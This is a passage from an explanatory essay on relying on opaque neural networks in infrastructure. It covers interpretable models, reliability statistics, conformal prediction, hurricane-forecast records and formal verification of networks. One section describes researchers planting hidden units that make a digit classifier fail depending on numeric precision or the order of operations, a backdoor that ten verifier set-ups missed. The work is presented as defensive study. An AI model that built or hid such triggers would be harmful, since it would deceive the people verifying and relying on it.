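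That error rate is less impressive than it sounds, because instability was rare. For the most severe fault, 222 of the 3,000 states were unstable, so a rule that always answered "stable" would have been wrong 7.4% of the time. One tree sorted states into four bands, from unstable to very stable. It put 11 of the 70 unstable test states in the next more stable band, so an operator relying on it would have missed about one unstable state in six. When the researchers moved the threshold so that half the states fell on each side, the trees grew to about 50 nodes and erred 7% to 11% of the time, though mostly on states close to the threshold.

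Neural networks have raised the standard that a readable model must meet. In *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model*, Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) tested 22 faults on a standard grid model with 68 connection points, called buses. Their main model is a neural network pre-trained on 100 million artificial datasets, which makes predictions from a table of examples without further training. With 120 examples per fault, it scored about 90% on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Boosted trees, which are hard to read, scored about five points lower. The other models, including an ordinary decision tree, needed roughly ten times as many examples to do as well.

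This is consistent with Rudin's point about noise, because the simulator always returns the same result for the same state and fault, so extra detail in a model can capture a real pattern. Rudin could fairly object that Arowolo and colleagues used an ordinary tree, not one of the newer optimised kind. Their network was also not good enough to trust blindly, since with 120 examples it caught only 81% of the insecure cases.

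A readable model outperformed a neural network in a different task, rerouting power by switching connections within substations. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network on a simulated 14-bus grid, then trained a decision tree to imitate its choices when a line was more than 85% loaded. They ran each model on 100 new three-week scenarios. The tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 scenarios and the network in 37. With no action, the grid ran to the end in 3.

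The network was a weak baseline because its training was short and it had probably not reached its best performance. The tree also briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit in one scenario, which its average result doesn't show. But the experiment shows that an operator can use a neural network to discover good actions and then put a readable model into service.

The tree picked the same action as the network in 78% of test states, but it relied mainly on which equipment was connected where, while the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were. The tree is therefore a poor explanation of the network, though it is a separate controller that people can inspect.

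### What happened in maintenance

Rudin's own infrastructure example is New York's underground electricity network, where her team predicted which manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and cable accounts from the nineteenth century. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and complex methods such as boosting did no better than logistic regression. Because power engineers could read the simpler models, they spotted errors in the data. Correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm had.

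*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) reports the opposite result for bridge maintenance. A neural network reached 97.8% accuracy on test data and clearly beat two kinds of readable decision tree. A "soft" tree, which replaces sharp yes-or-no tests with gradual ones, came close to the network, but it had more than 400 parameters and was hardly easier to read, so a tree-shaped model is not necessarily interpretable.

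### Physics-informed networks are a different remedy

A physics-informed neural network learns from physical equations as well as data. Suppose a network forecasts the water level in a tank with a floor area of 100 m². The level can only rise if more water flows in than out, so training can penalise forecasts that break this rule:

total error = forecast error + λ × (100 × rise in level − inflow + outflow)²

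If 50 m³ flows in and 30 m³ flows out in an hour, the remaining 20 m³ should raise the level by 0.2 m. If a network forecasts the same flows but a rise of 0.5 m, its forecast includes 30 m³ of water that has no source, and the penalty pushes its weights towards a physically possible forecast.

Penalizing a network during training for violating physical rules can make its forecasts more plausible, especially when data are scarce. But if the network forecasts an outflow of 10 m³ and a rise of 0.4 m, and both numbers are wrong but still balance the equation, there is no penalty. An engineer still can't tell from the weights why the network forecast so little demand. The penalty also does not guarantee that forecasts on new data will satisfy the rule.

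Rudin uses a broad definition of "interpretable" that can include models with physical constraints. This suits someone who wants to know that a model behaves sensibly, but it can mislead a buyer who wants to follow how the model reached an output. A vendor that offers a "physics-informed" model has told the buyer which equations it trained the model to satisfy, but the buyer should still ask whether anyone can read the model.

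### Which infrastructure tasks suit a readable model?

Rudin's argument holds best when the inputs are a modest number of named quantities and the outcomes are noisy. Using age, load and repair history to predict which cables, pumps or transformers will fail, or to decide which to inspect first, fits this description. For these tasks, an operator should start with a readable model and expect a vendor to justify anything more complicated.

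The argument for readable models is weakest for photographs, sound recordings and weather maps. A single pixel in a picture of an insulator means almost nothing, so a rule about that pixel would be readable but useless. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of its training images. It might match one patch to a stored picture of a crack, and that match is part of its calculation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. However, a deep network still determines what counts as similar, and an inspector may not know whether it matched the crack or the shadow beside it.

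Experts can sometimes turn raw signals into meaningful inputs for a readable model. An engineer might reduce a pump's vibration recording to its strength at a few informative frequencies, then give those numbers to a decision tree. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) shows how much this can help. A neural network given only the coefficients of cubic equations classified whether their roots were all real with 98.5% accuracy. A decision tree given one ratio from algebra was right every time, using a single threshold. Most of the improvement came from the choice of input, since a neural network given the right ratio also reached 100% on the easier, quadratic version. The ratio was already known to mathematicians, and there may be no known equivalent for a failing bearing.

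Finding good inputs takes time from people who understand both the equipment and the data. Rudin thinks that, in a high-stakes setting, their time costs less than a flawed model would. That is probably true for a national grid operator, but a small water company may have nobody who can do the work.

For grid security, a readable model can do part of the job. A decision tree can work well for a few faults near one power station, but a large grid may need a separate tree for each of hundreds or thousands of faults. A thousand trees with 20 nodes each would have 20,000 nodes, too many for anyone to review as a whole. An engineer could still read the path behind a single warning. After a line was upgraded, she could also search for every test that mentioned it, which she could not do with a neural network.

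For these borderline tasks, an operator can write Rudin's milder rule into its purchase contracts. The vendor would have to train the best readable model it can on the same data as its network and report both models' missed alarms and false alarms. Say the network catches 97 of 100 dangerous states. If a ten-rule tree catches 96 with no more false alarms, the operator has little reason to buy the network. If the tree catches only 80, the operator has good reason to consider the network but still needs grounds for relying on it.

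## Is a good track record enough?

One reason to rely on a network that nobody can interpret is that it has worked well so far. People rely on some medicines for the same reason. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

### The case for reliability without explanation

Some philosophers of medicine conclude that doctors should judge an opaque model by careful tests of its accuracy. They distrust plausible explanations because medicine has a long history of wrong ones. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as they could from breast cancer patients, believing this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. A hospital that prefers a less accurate model because people can understand how it works may leave some patients undiagnosed.

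On this view, if the networks in the pneumonia case had learned that asthmatic patients seldom died, their prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care. The hospital's mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who could go without that care. The remedy would be to test a model on the exact decision it will inform, and to use it only for that decision.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people have good reason to believe a model's outputs if a reliable process produced them, a view they call computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on a poor simplification, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that explanation methods can replace this evidence, because the method may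 itself be opaque, and then the user has to trust two black boxes.

However, they do not think reliability settles what to do. Two doctors may both believe a model that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Control-room staff who fully believe a risk score of 1.3 must still decide whether to reroute power, which costs money and puts more load on other lines.

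Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, add that critics demand more transparency from machines than from people. A loan officer may decide largely on a first impression and invent the reasons afterwards without realising it. Courts and public bodies accept a few sentences of practical reasons from the people who work there, without requiring an account of how their brains reached the decision. The judgement of a shift supervisor with 30 years' experience who says that a line "didn't look right" is as hard to inspect as that of a neural network.

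### Why ask more of machines?

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system on the aircraft relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the nose. When the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Knowing that the design depended on one sensor would help prevent another crash, whereas saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high, as one might explain a person's mistake, would not. Engineers can also change an algorithm's design far more easily than a colleague's brain, so they have more responsibility for how the algorithm behaves.

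They also argue that some networks cannot meet even the human standard. A network may depend on a combination of pixels that matches no human concept, so no one can give a practical reason for its output.

The software on the 737 MAX was not a neural network, so the crash shows the value of knowing a system's design rather than of understanding its weights. The design is also easier to learn. An operator can ask a vendor which sensors a network uses and test what happens when each one fails, even if nobody can interpret the network's weights.

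In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that even if machines are as transparent as people, it doesn't follow that nobody should want them to be more transparent. He is right, at least about control rooms, because people are opaque in more familiar ways. Colleagues know how a tired or inexperienced supervisor tends to go wrong, and a supervisor who has given a reason will often try to act consistently with it later. Supervisors also tend to make different mistakes from one another, unlike 50 copies of the same network.

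An excellent track record is also of little use if staff ignore the model, as Swissgrid's staff mostly did while its autopilot only gave advice. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretable models partly because doctors may prefer them to more accurate black boxes.

### Does the comparison with medicine carry over?

The medical argument is strongest where people know little about causes. Engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, so nobody would accept one just because similar-looking bridges had stayed up. They can also calculate how much of a power grid or waterworks will behave. If a neural network recommends opening a valve, an engineer can calculate what will happen to the pressure and reject the advice if the result is unsafe. Demand for electricity and the decay of buried pipes are harder to predict from theory, so the medical argument applies better to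 them.

Medicine can also test treatments with randomized trials, which infrastructure often cannot use. A drug trial can give a treatment to a random half of several thousand patients and compare the two groups. A country has one transmission grid and cannot split it into two groups this way. But a water company with 2,000 pumps could let a model schedule maintenance for 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and count the breakdowns in each group. Operators that want to rely on a model's track record should run such trials where they can.

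Two other differences from medicine make a track record less valuable in infrastructure. Aspirin stays the same for decades, but a vendor can replace a neural network overnight. Harm from a drug is also usually limited to the patient who took it, whereas a failure on a grid can spread.

### How many successes are enough?

Suppose a network decides when to shut down a pumping station. The operator wants evidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions that call for a shutdown. If the network fails with probability *p* on each demand, and the demands are independent, its chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is

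(1 − p)ⁿ

A network that fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 demands does not meet the target but could pass a short test by luck. For 99% confidence, the test must be long enough that such a network would pass at most 1% of the time:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.01

n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 46,050

The operator therefore needs about 46,000 demands without a failure. A test planned to allow one failure would need about 66,000.

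Some systems work continuously, so engineers count failures per hour instead. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours, the operator needs

e^(−T/1,000,000,000) ≤ 0.05

T ≥ 1,000,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 billion hours

At 8,760 hours a year, this would take about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut that to 342 years, provided the copies ran under independent conditions.

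| Claim | Confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 99% | 459 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 99% | 4,603 demands |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 99% | 46,050 demands |
| Fails less than once per million hours | 95% | 342 years |
| Fails less than once per billion hours | 95% | 342,000 years |

Safety engineers have known about this difficulty for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take about 114 years to appear.

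Another approach is to fix faults during testing and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steadily as bugs were removed. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to about 16 months. Rare shutdown decisions might qualify, but only if somebody can build a realistic simulator and knows the right answer in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the greater doubt was now whether the simulator and the answers used to check the results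 could be trusted.

The same two researchers had earlier calculated what a good record implies about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate. After watching it run for t₀ hours without failing, she should put its chance of surviving another *t* hours at

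t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So a program that has run perfectly for a year has an even chance of lasting another year and only a 1 in 11 chance of lasting another ten. An engineer may have other reasons to be more optimistic, but then most of her confidence comes from those reasons and not from the track record. A vendor's reputation adds less than one might expect. If a vendor's last ten products all met their targets, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

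Even so, targets have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article compares two British reactor designs. The protection system of Sizewell B had to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands, while the limit for the proposed UK EPR was 1 in a billion. By the calculation above, demonstrating the newer target would take 4.6 billion failure-free trials. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the standard behind industry's safety integrity levels, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly ever demonstrate such extreme reliability.

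All of this applies to conventional software too, but engineers can also get evidence from reading its code. They can't do that with an opaque network, so they have to rely more on its track record.

### Normal days say little about emergencies

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions the network will face. An operator that logged its network's output every five minutes would have 46,050 entries in 160 days, but far fewer independent trials, because each entry would be almost the same as the one before. The entries would also cover less than half a year of weather.

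Over ten years of hourly grid records, a network that was wrong throughout one ten-hour blackout and right in every other hour would be 99.99% accurate. Counting only emergencies is less misleading. If a network has handled ten separate emergencies without failing, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 26% of emergencies, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

A long record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper mentions that US telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. AT&T traced that outage to a fault in software it had installed a few weeks earlier. Even a repair can add a new fault, so a network's record before an update is evidence about the updated version only if someone can show that the update did no harm.

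Distribution shift can make a record misleading even when nobody touches the network. Suppose a network fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary demands but on 1 in 10 demands that arise during a certain kind of storm. If such storms account for 1 in 10,000 demands, the overall failure rate is

0.9999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00002

That is 1 in 50,000, comfortably within the target, and the network would have about a 40% chance of passing the 46,050-demand test. If the climate or the grid then changes so that these storms account for 1 in 100 demands, the failure rate becomes

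0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The network now fails on about 1 in 1,000 demands, ten times the limit, although its weights and certificate have not changed. The operator could not have predicted this from the test, which measured the failure rate only for the old mix of conditions.

### Error bars for a black box

Staff can also use a record to estimate how uncertain each new forecast is. Conformal prediction, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, turns a model's past errors into a range that should contain the true value a chosen share of the time. It needs only the model's forecasts and the outcomes, so it works on any black-box model.

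Suppose an operator wants a range that contains tomorrow's electricity demand with 90% probability. It takes 99 past days that played no part in training, works out how far the forecast was off on each, and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 400 MW and tomorrow's forecast is 20,000 MW, the range is 19,600 to 20,400 MW. In general, with *n* past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the operator uses the error in position

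k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

Tomorrow's error and the other 99 make a set of 100. If tomorrow is like the other days, its error is equally likely to have any rank in that set, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model's range will be too wide to be useful.

The argument depends on the new day being "a day like the rest". Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, which means the 100 days would be just as probable in any other order. A heatwave, a new tariff or steady growth in solar power breaks it. An error of 1,500 MW, like the one Hydro-Québec's oldest model was heading for in May 2024, would fall far outside a range based on ordinary days.

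Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If 5% of days are heatwaves, the ranges could contain the true demand on only 52% of heatwave days and 92% of other days, and still achieve 90% overall. Very high confidence also requires a lot of data. A 99.99% range needs at least 9,999 past cases, or about 27 years of daily forecasts. Newer versions of the method widen the range after each miss, which helps when conditions change slowly. In a sudden emergency, however, the range widens only after the misses that staff most needed to avoid.

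### One right answer or many

Test scores can also overstate reliability if the system tries each question only once. Suppose a language-model assistant scores 97% on such a test. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and always answers the rest correctly, it will still score 97% when it has to answer each question correctly five times in a row. But if it has a 3% chance of failing any question on each try, its chance of answering a question correctly five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

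A test that asks each question only once cannot show whether the assistant gets the same questions wrong every time or makes errors at random. Consistent errors are easier to manage, because staff can find out which questions the assistant gets wrong and answer those themselves.

An operator testing a language-model assistant should therefore ask each question several times, in different words, and count a single wrong answer as a failure. Repeating an identical test on a small control network with fixed weights is pointless, but changing the inputs slightly is still worthwhile, because adversarial examples have shown that small changes can cause errors.

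### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting shows how a good track record can justify relying on a black-box model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025. New models usually need years of refinement, but by the end of its first Atlantic season this one was among the best at predicting both the path and strength of storms.

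DeepMind's hurricane model did well again in 2026. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) gives scores up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. The model predicted storms' paths better than any other publicly available model in the comparison, and it beat the Center's official forecasts by up to 30% at five days. In October, conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head for south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The storm came ashore there, near Destin.

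DeepMind's model was much less impressive at predicting storm strength. It only matched the official forecast, and an older method that combines several models did better. In 2025, a European AI model predicted paths about as well as DeepMind's, but its strength forecasts were worse than historical averages. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by a factor of three on the 2025 storms. An emergency manager who had trusted the model's strength forecasts in 2025 because its path forecasts were accurate would have been badly misled.

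Forecasters also keep their forecasts steady, which average error does not measure. DeepMind's model had the smallest errors for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its early predictions jumped around from one run to the next. The Center gives up some accuracy for steadiness because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a track that swings back and forth every six hours.

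The record is informative for several reasons. Models issue new forecasts every few hours, and within five days everyone can see where the storm went. Forecasters can compare rival models on the same storms, and an outsider such as Franklin can score them. Errors are measured in miles, so people can see a model getting worse before it fails completely. However, forecasts of the same storm are not independent, and two seasons contain a limited number of storms, so the record provides less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. It is still good evidence for giving the model's path forecasts a lot of weight next season, with other models and experienced people there to help catch errors.

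A network that decides when to shut down a reactor would have almost none of these advantages. If each plant had one genuine demand a year, 400 plants with identical networks would need 115 years to accumulate 46,050 demands. Many outcomes would also be ambiguous. When a hurricane forecast is wrong, people can see the storm go somewhere else, but after a shutdown nobody can see what would have happened if the plant had kept running. The operator might record a needless shutdown as a success, much as the hospital records made asthma look harmless. A missed shutdown would be obvious, but an operator cannot wait for one to find out whether the network works.

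## Can a network's behaviour be proved without understanding it?

A track record covers only the situations that have already come up. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has ever seen. For a neural network *f*, the claim has the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where X is the range of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Nobody needs to know why the weights have the values they do. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, works directly on the numbers. It ends with a proof, with a counterexample (an input in the range that breaks the rule), or with no answer because it ran out of time. A search for adversarial examples can produce only counterexamples.

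### Proving that the alarm will sound

Suppose the sensors on the toy network's power line report a loading of 0.9 and a wind share of 0.6, but each reading could be wrong by up to 0.05. An engineer wants to be sure the alarm will sound whatever the true values are. She cannot test every combination, because there are infinitely many.

Interval arithmetic passes whole ranges through the network, as Thrun's rule-extraction method did in 1994. Loading lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and wind between 0.55 and 0.65, so:

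- a + b − 1 lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and so does h₁
- a − b lies between 0.20 and 0.40, and so does h₂
- r = 2h₁ + h₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.6

The alarm sounds at 1, so a few additions have proved that it will sound for every combination in the range.

If the readings could be wrong by 0.06, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.38 + 0.18 = 0.94, and the proof fails, even though the lowest score the network can produce in that range is 1.06. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic uses a wind share of 0.54 for the lowest h₁ and 0.66 for the lowest h₂, and wind cannot have both values at once.

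Keeping *a* and *b* as symbols repairs this. Both hidden units stay above zero throughout the range, so

r = 2(a + b − 1) + (a − b) = 3a + b − 2

The lowest value is r = 1.06, at a = 0.84 and b = 0.54. With symbols, the proof works for errors of up to 0.075, where the lowest score is exactly 1.0. A failed proof may therefore reflect a crude method rather than a dangerous network.

### Splitting into cases

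The single formula worked because both hidden units were certain to be above zero. Now suppose loading lies between 0.80 and 0.90 and wind between 0.65 and 0.85. Either could be the larger, so h₂ may be at zero or above it. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 2 × 0.45 + 0 = 0.90, which is too low. The engineer can instead treat the two possibilities separately:

- If loading is at least as high as wind, r = 3a + b − 2, which is at least 1.05.
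- If wind is higher than loading, h₂ is zero and r = 2(a + b − 1). Wind must then be above 0.80 too, so r is above 1.2.

The alarm sounds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each hidden unit that might be at zero or above it can double the number of cases to check, so 300 such units give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

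The best current verifiers avoid many splits by replacing the bend in each unit with straight lines. For example, max(0, a − b) is never less than a − b, so r is never less than 3a + b − 2, whichever of loading and wind is larger. This proves that r is at least 1.05 without any split. In a large network, the lines become less accurate from layer to layer, and the verifier splits cases when the resulting bound is too loose.

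### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been looking up manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and were exploring replacing it with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network had 300 hidden units, took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scored five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations that fell between the simulated ones.

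Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving sets of linear constraints. It lets hidden units temporarily break the max(0, …) rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it several times. Often, only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
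| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar conditions | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks | 11 hours |
| The network advises a strong right turn when a nearby aircraft approaches from the left | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
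| After advising "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The 35 failures were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The failure in the last row was a real discrepancy with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

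### What verifiers can do now

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about them within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, usually needed only a few seconds. In 2017, the first property in the table took an average of 2.7 hours per network to check. Some of the improvement comes from graphics chips, which can process many cases at once.

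The competition has grown quickly. Its main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from 16 the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the 2026 main track, or 94%. Its results varied widely between sets:

| Task | Weights in the largest network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
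|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generator settings on a power grid | 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising objects in photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising objects with small transformers | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

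The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard its behaviour is to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the questions about it let only a single pixel vary, which makes them easier. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more complicated steps than max(0, …). The transformers tested had only two or three layers, but the winner left more than a third of the questions about them unanswered.

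### Worst cases on power grids

Grid operators must repeatedly find the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any equipment. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. A neural network can approximate the answer a hundred times faster than a conventional solver, but its answer may break a physical limit.

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) presented the first formal guarantees for neural networks in power systems, using networks that classify the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) then examined how far a network that sets generator output could exceed a limit in the worst case. The answer is in megawatts, which is more useful to an engineer than knowing only that the network was not proved to stay within the limit.

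They trained networks with three layers of 50 hidden units on standard test grids of up to 300 connection points, or buses. Demand at each location could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. To find the worst case, they rewrote every hidden unit as a set of linear constraints with a switch *s* that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ U·s, h ≤ x − L·(1 − s)

Here *x* is the weighted sum that enters the unit, *h* is the unit's output, and *L* and *U* are the lowest and highest values *x* can take. The constraints force *h* to equal *x* when *s* is 1 and zero when *s* is 0. An optimisation program could then search every combination of switch settings and demand for the largest violation.

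The table compares the largest violations among 100,000 sampled demand patterns with the worst cases, averaged over five networks per grid.

| Test grid | Line overload: worst in samples | Line overload: worst case | Generator violation: worst in samples | Generator violation: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 37 MW | 120 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW |
| 57 buses | 0 MW | 0 MW | 4 MW | 24 MW |
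| 118 buses | 16 MW | 511 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW |
| 300 buses | 693 MW | 3,449 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was almost 33 times as large as any in the 100,000 sampled demand patterns. On the 57-bus grid, the method showed that no demand pattern in the range would overload a line. The calculations took about five minutes per network on a laptop.

The worst cases occurred at the edges of the input range, so Venzke and colleagues trained the networks on demand from 60% to 100% but allowed their use only from 68% to 92%. On three of the grids, every worst case fell to less than a fifth of its original size. An operator could do the same by making a model's validity domain, the range of conditions for which it has been tested and approved, narrower than the range of its training data.

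However, these guarantees assume that more than half the hidden units each stay either at zero or above it. The researchers made this assumption to save time, because those units had never switched between the two in the samples. A demand pattern outside the samples might make one switch, and the true worst case could then differ. The calculations also assumed a fixed grid layout and constant voltages, so they would not cover a day when a line was out of service.

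Later work has dropped the assumption of constant voltage. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes networks for more realistic models of grids with up to 793 buses. Its method builds verification into training, so that the network learns to avoid its worst cases. This cut the worst violations by a factor of ten to a hundred but did not eliminate them. The method also does not yet check how fast generators can change their output.

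The competition's power-grid questions are similar. The 62 proofs are impressive, but they don't show that the networks are fit to run a grid. The people who set the questions adjusted the permitted violations until a simple search could no longer find a counterexample. This makes the questions a demanding test of verifiers, but a grid operator would have to base its tolerances on what its equipment can withstand.

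### Someone has to choose the property

Grids suit formal verification because their limits are numbers. Engineers can also specify how an output should respond to a change. In the toy network, higher loading never lowers the risk score, which is easy to prove because neither hidden unit falls when *a* rises. But a little wind lowers the score of a heavily loaded line, so "more wind never lowers the score" is false. Whether that is an error in the network depends on the line, which the verifier has no information about.

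Nobody can write a formula that defines "cracked" in terms of the pixels in a photograph of an insulator. The usual substitute is to prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular photograph will not change the network's answer, but that answer could still be wrong. A network that had learned to detect grey skies instead of cracks could pass this test, because small changes to pixels do not turn a grey sky blue.

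Networks that process text are harder still to verify. One set of competition problems involves small classifiers that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a box of such lists around several rewordings of a sentence. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions and found counterexamples to 662. The proofs covered only the classifier, not the much larger language model that supplied the numbers.

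Proving several sensible properties may also fall short of what people want. Katz and colleagues proved that their networks give certain advice in certain encounters. They deferred the question of whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid collisions.

### When outputs change the inputs

That question is difficult because each turn the aircraft makes changes the network's next input. The toy network has the same problem when used in a closed loop. An engineer could prove that the alarm sounds at a loading of 0.9 and a wind share of 0.6, and that it clears at 0.8 and 0.5, but the system could still switch the wind farms off and on all day.

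To rule this out, she would need equations for how the grid responds, and she would have to track the whole range of possible states from one step to the next. Any overestimate of that range would compound. If each step made the range 10% wider than it should be, it would be more than 100 times too wide after 50 steps.

Verifiers can already prove how a neural network will behave in small systems without anyone understanding how the network works. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 questions about whether a neural network keeps a simulated drone stable. The drone's movements came from a second neural network trained to imitate its physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that imitation is accurate. Three tools settled every question in another set, which covered control tasks described by two to six quantities, but a regional grid has thousands of such quantities.

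### The computer that runs the network

Computers round numbers that mathematicians treat as exact. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of the additions can also change the result, and graphics chips may change that order from one run to the next.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed how someone could exploit this. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added hidden units that detect how the computer rounds. One version was 98.11% accurate on a 64-bit system and 0.11% accurate on a 32-bit one. Another failed when a graphics chip processed one picture at a time but worked normally when it processed ten. The researchers then ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks. All ten missed both the version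 triggered by precision and the hardest version triggered by the order of additions, although the latter did not misbehave in any of the eight computing environments they tried.

This attack requires a saboteur, so it is mainly a reason to care about who supplied the model. Ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny, and an engineer can allow for them by requiring a margin. With sensor errors of up to 0.075, the toy network's lowest score is exactly 1.0, so a computer might calculate 0.9999999 and not raise the alarm. With errors of up to 0.06, the lowest score is 1.06, and ordinary rounding is harmless.

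Szász and colleagues think a verifier could give a real guarantee if it were given the precision, rounding rules and exact order of operations of the computer that will run the network, and if that computer always worked in the same way. A small industrial controller that does one calculation at a time could meet these conditions more easily than a data centre. A vendor that changes the hardware would have to redo the proof.

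### Checking the verifier

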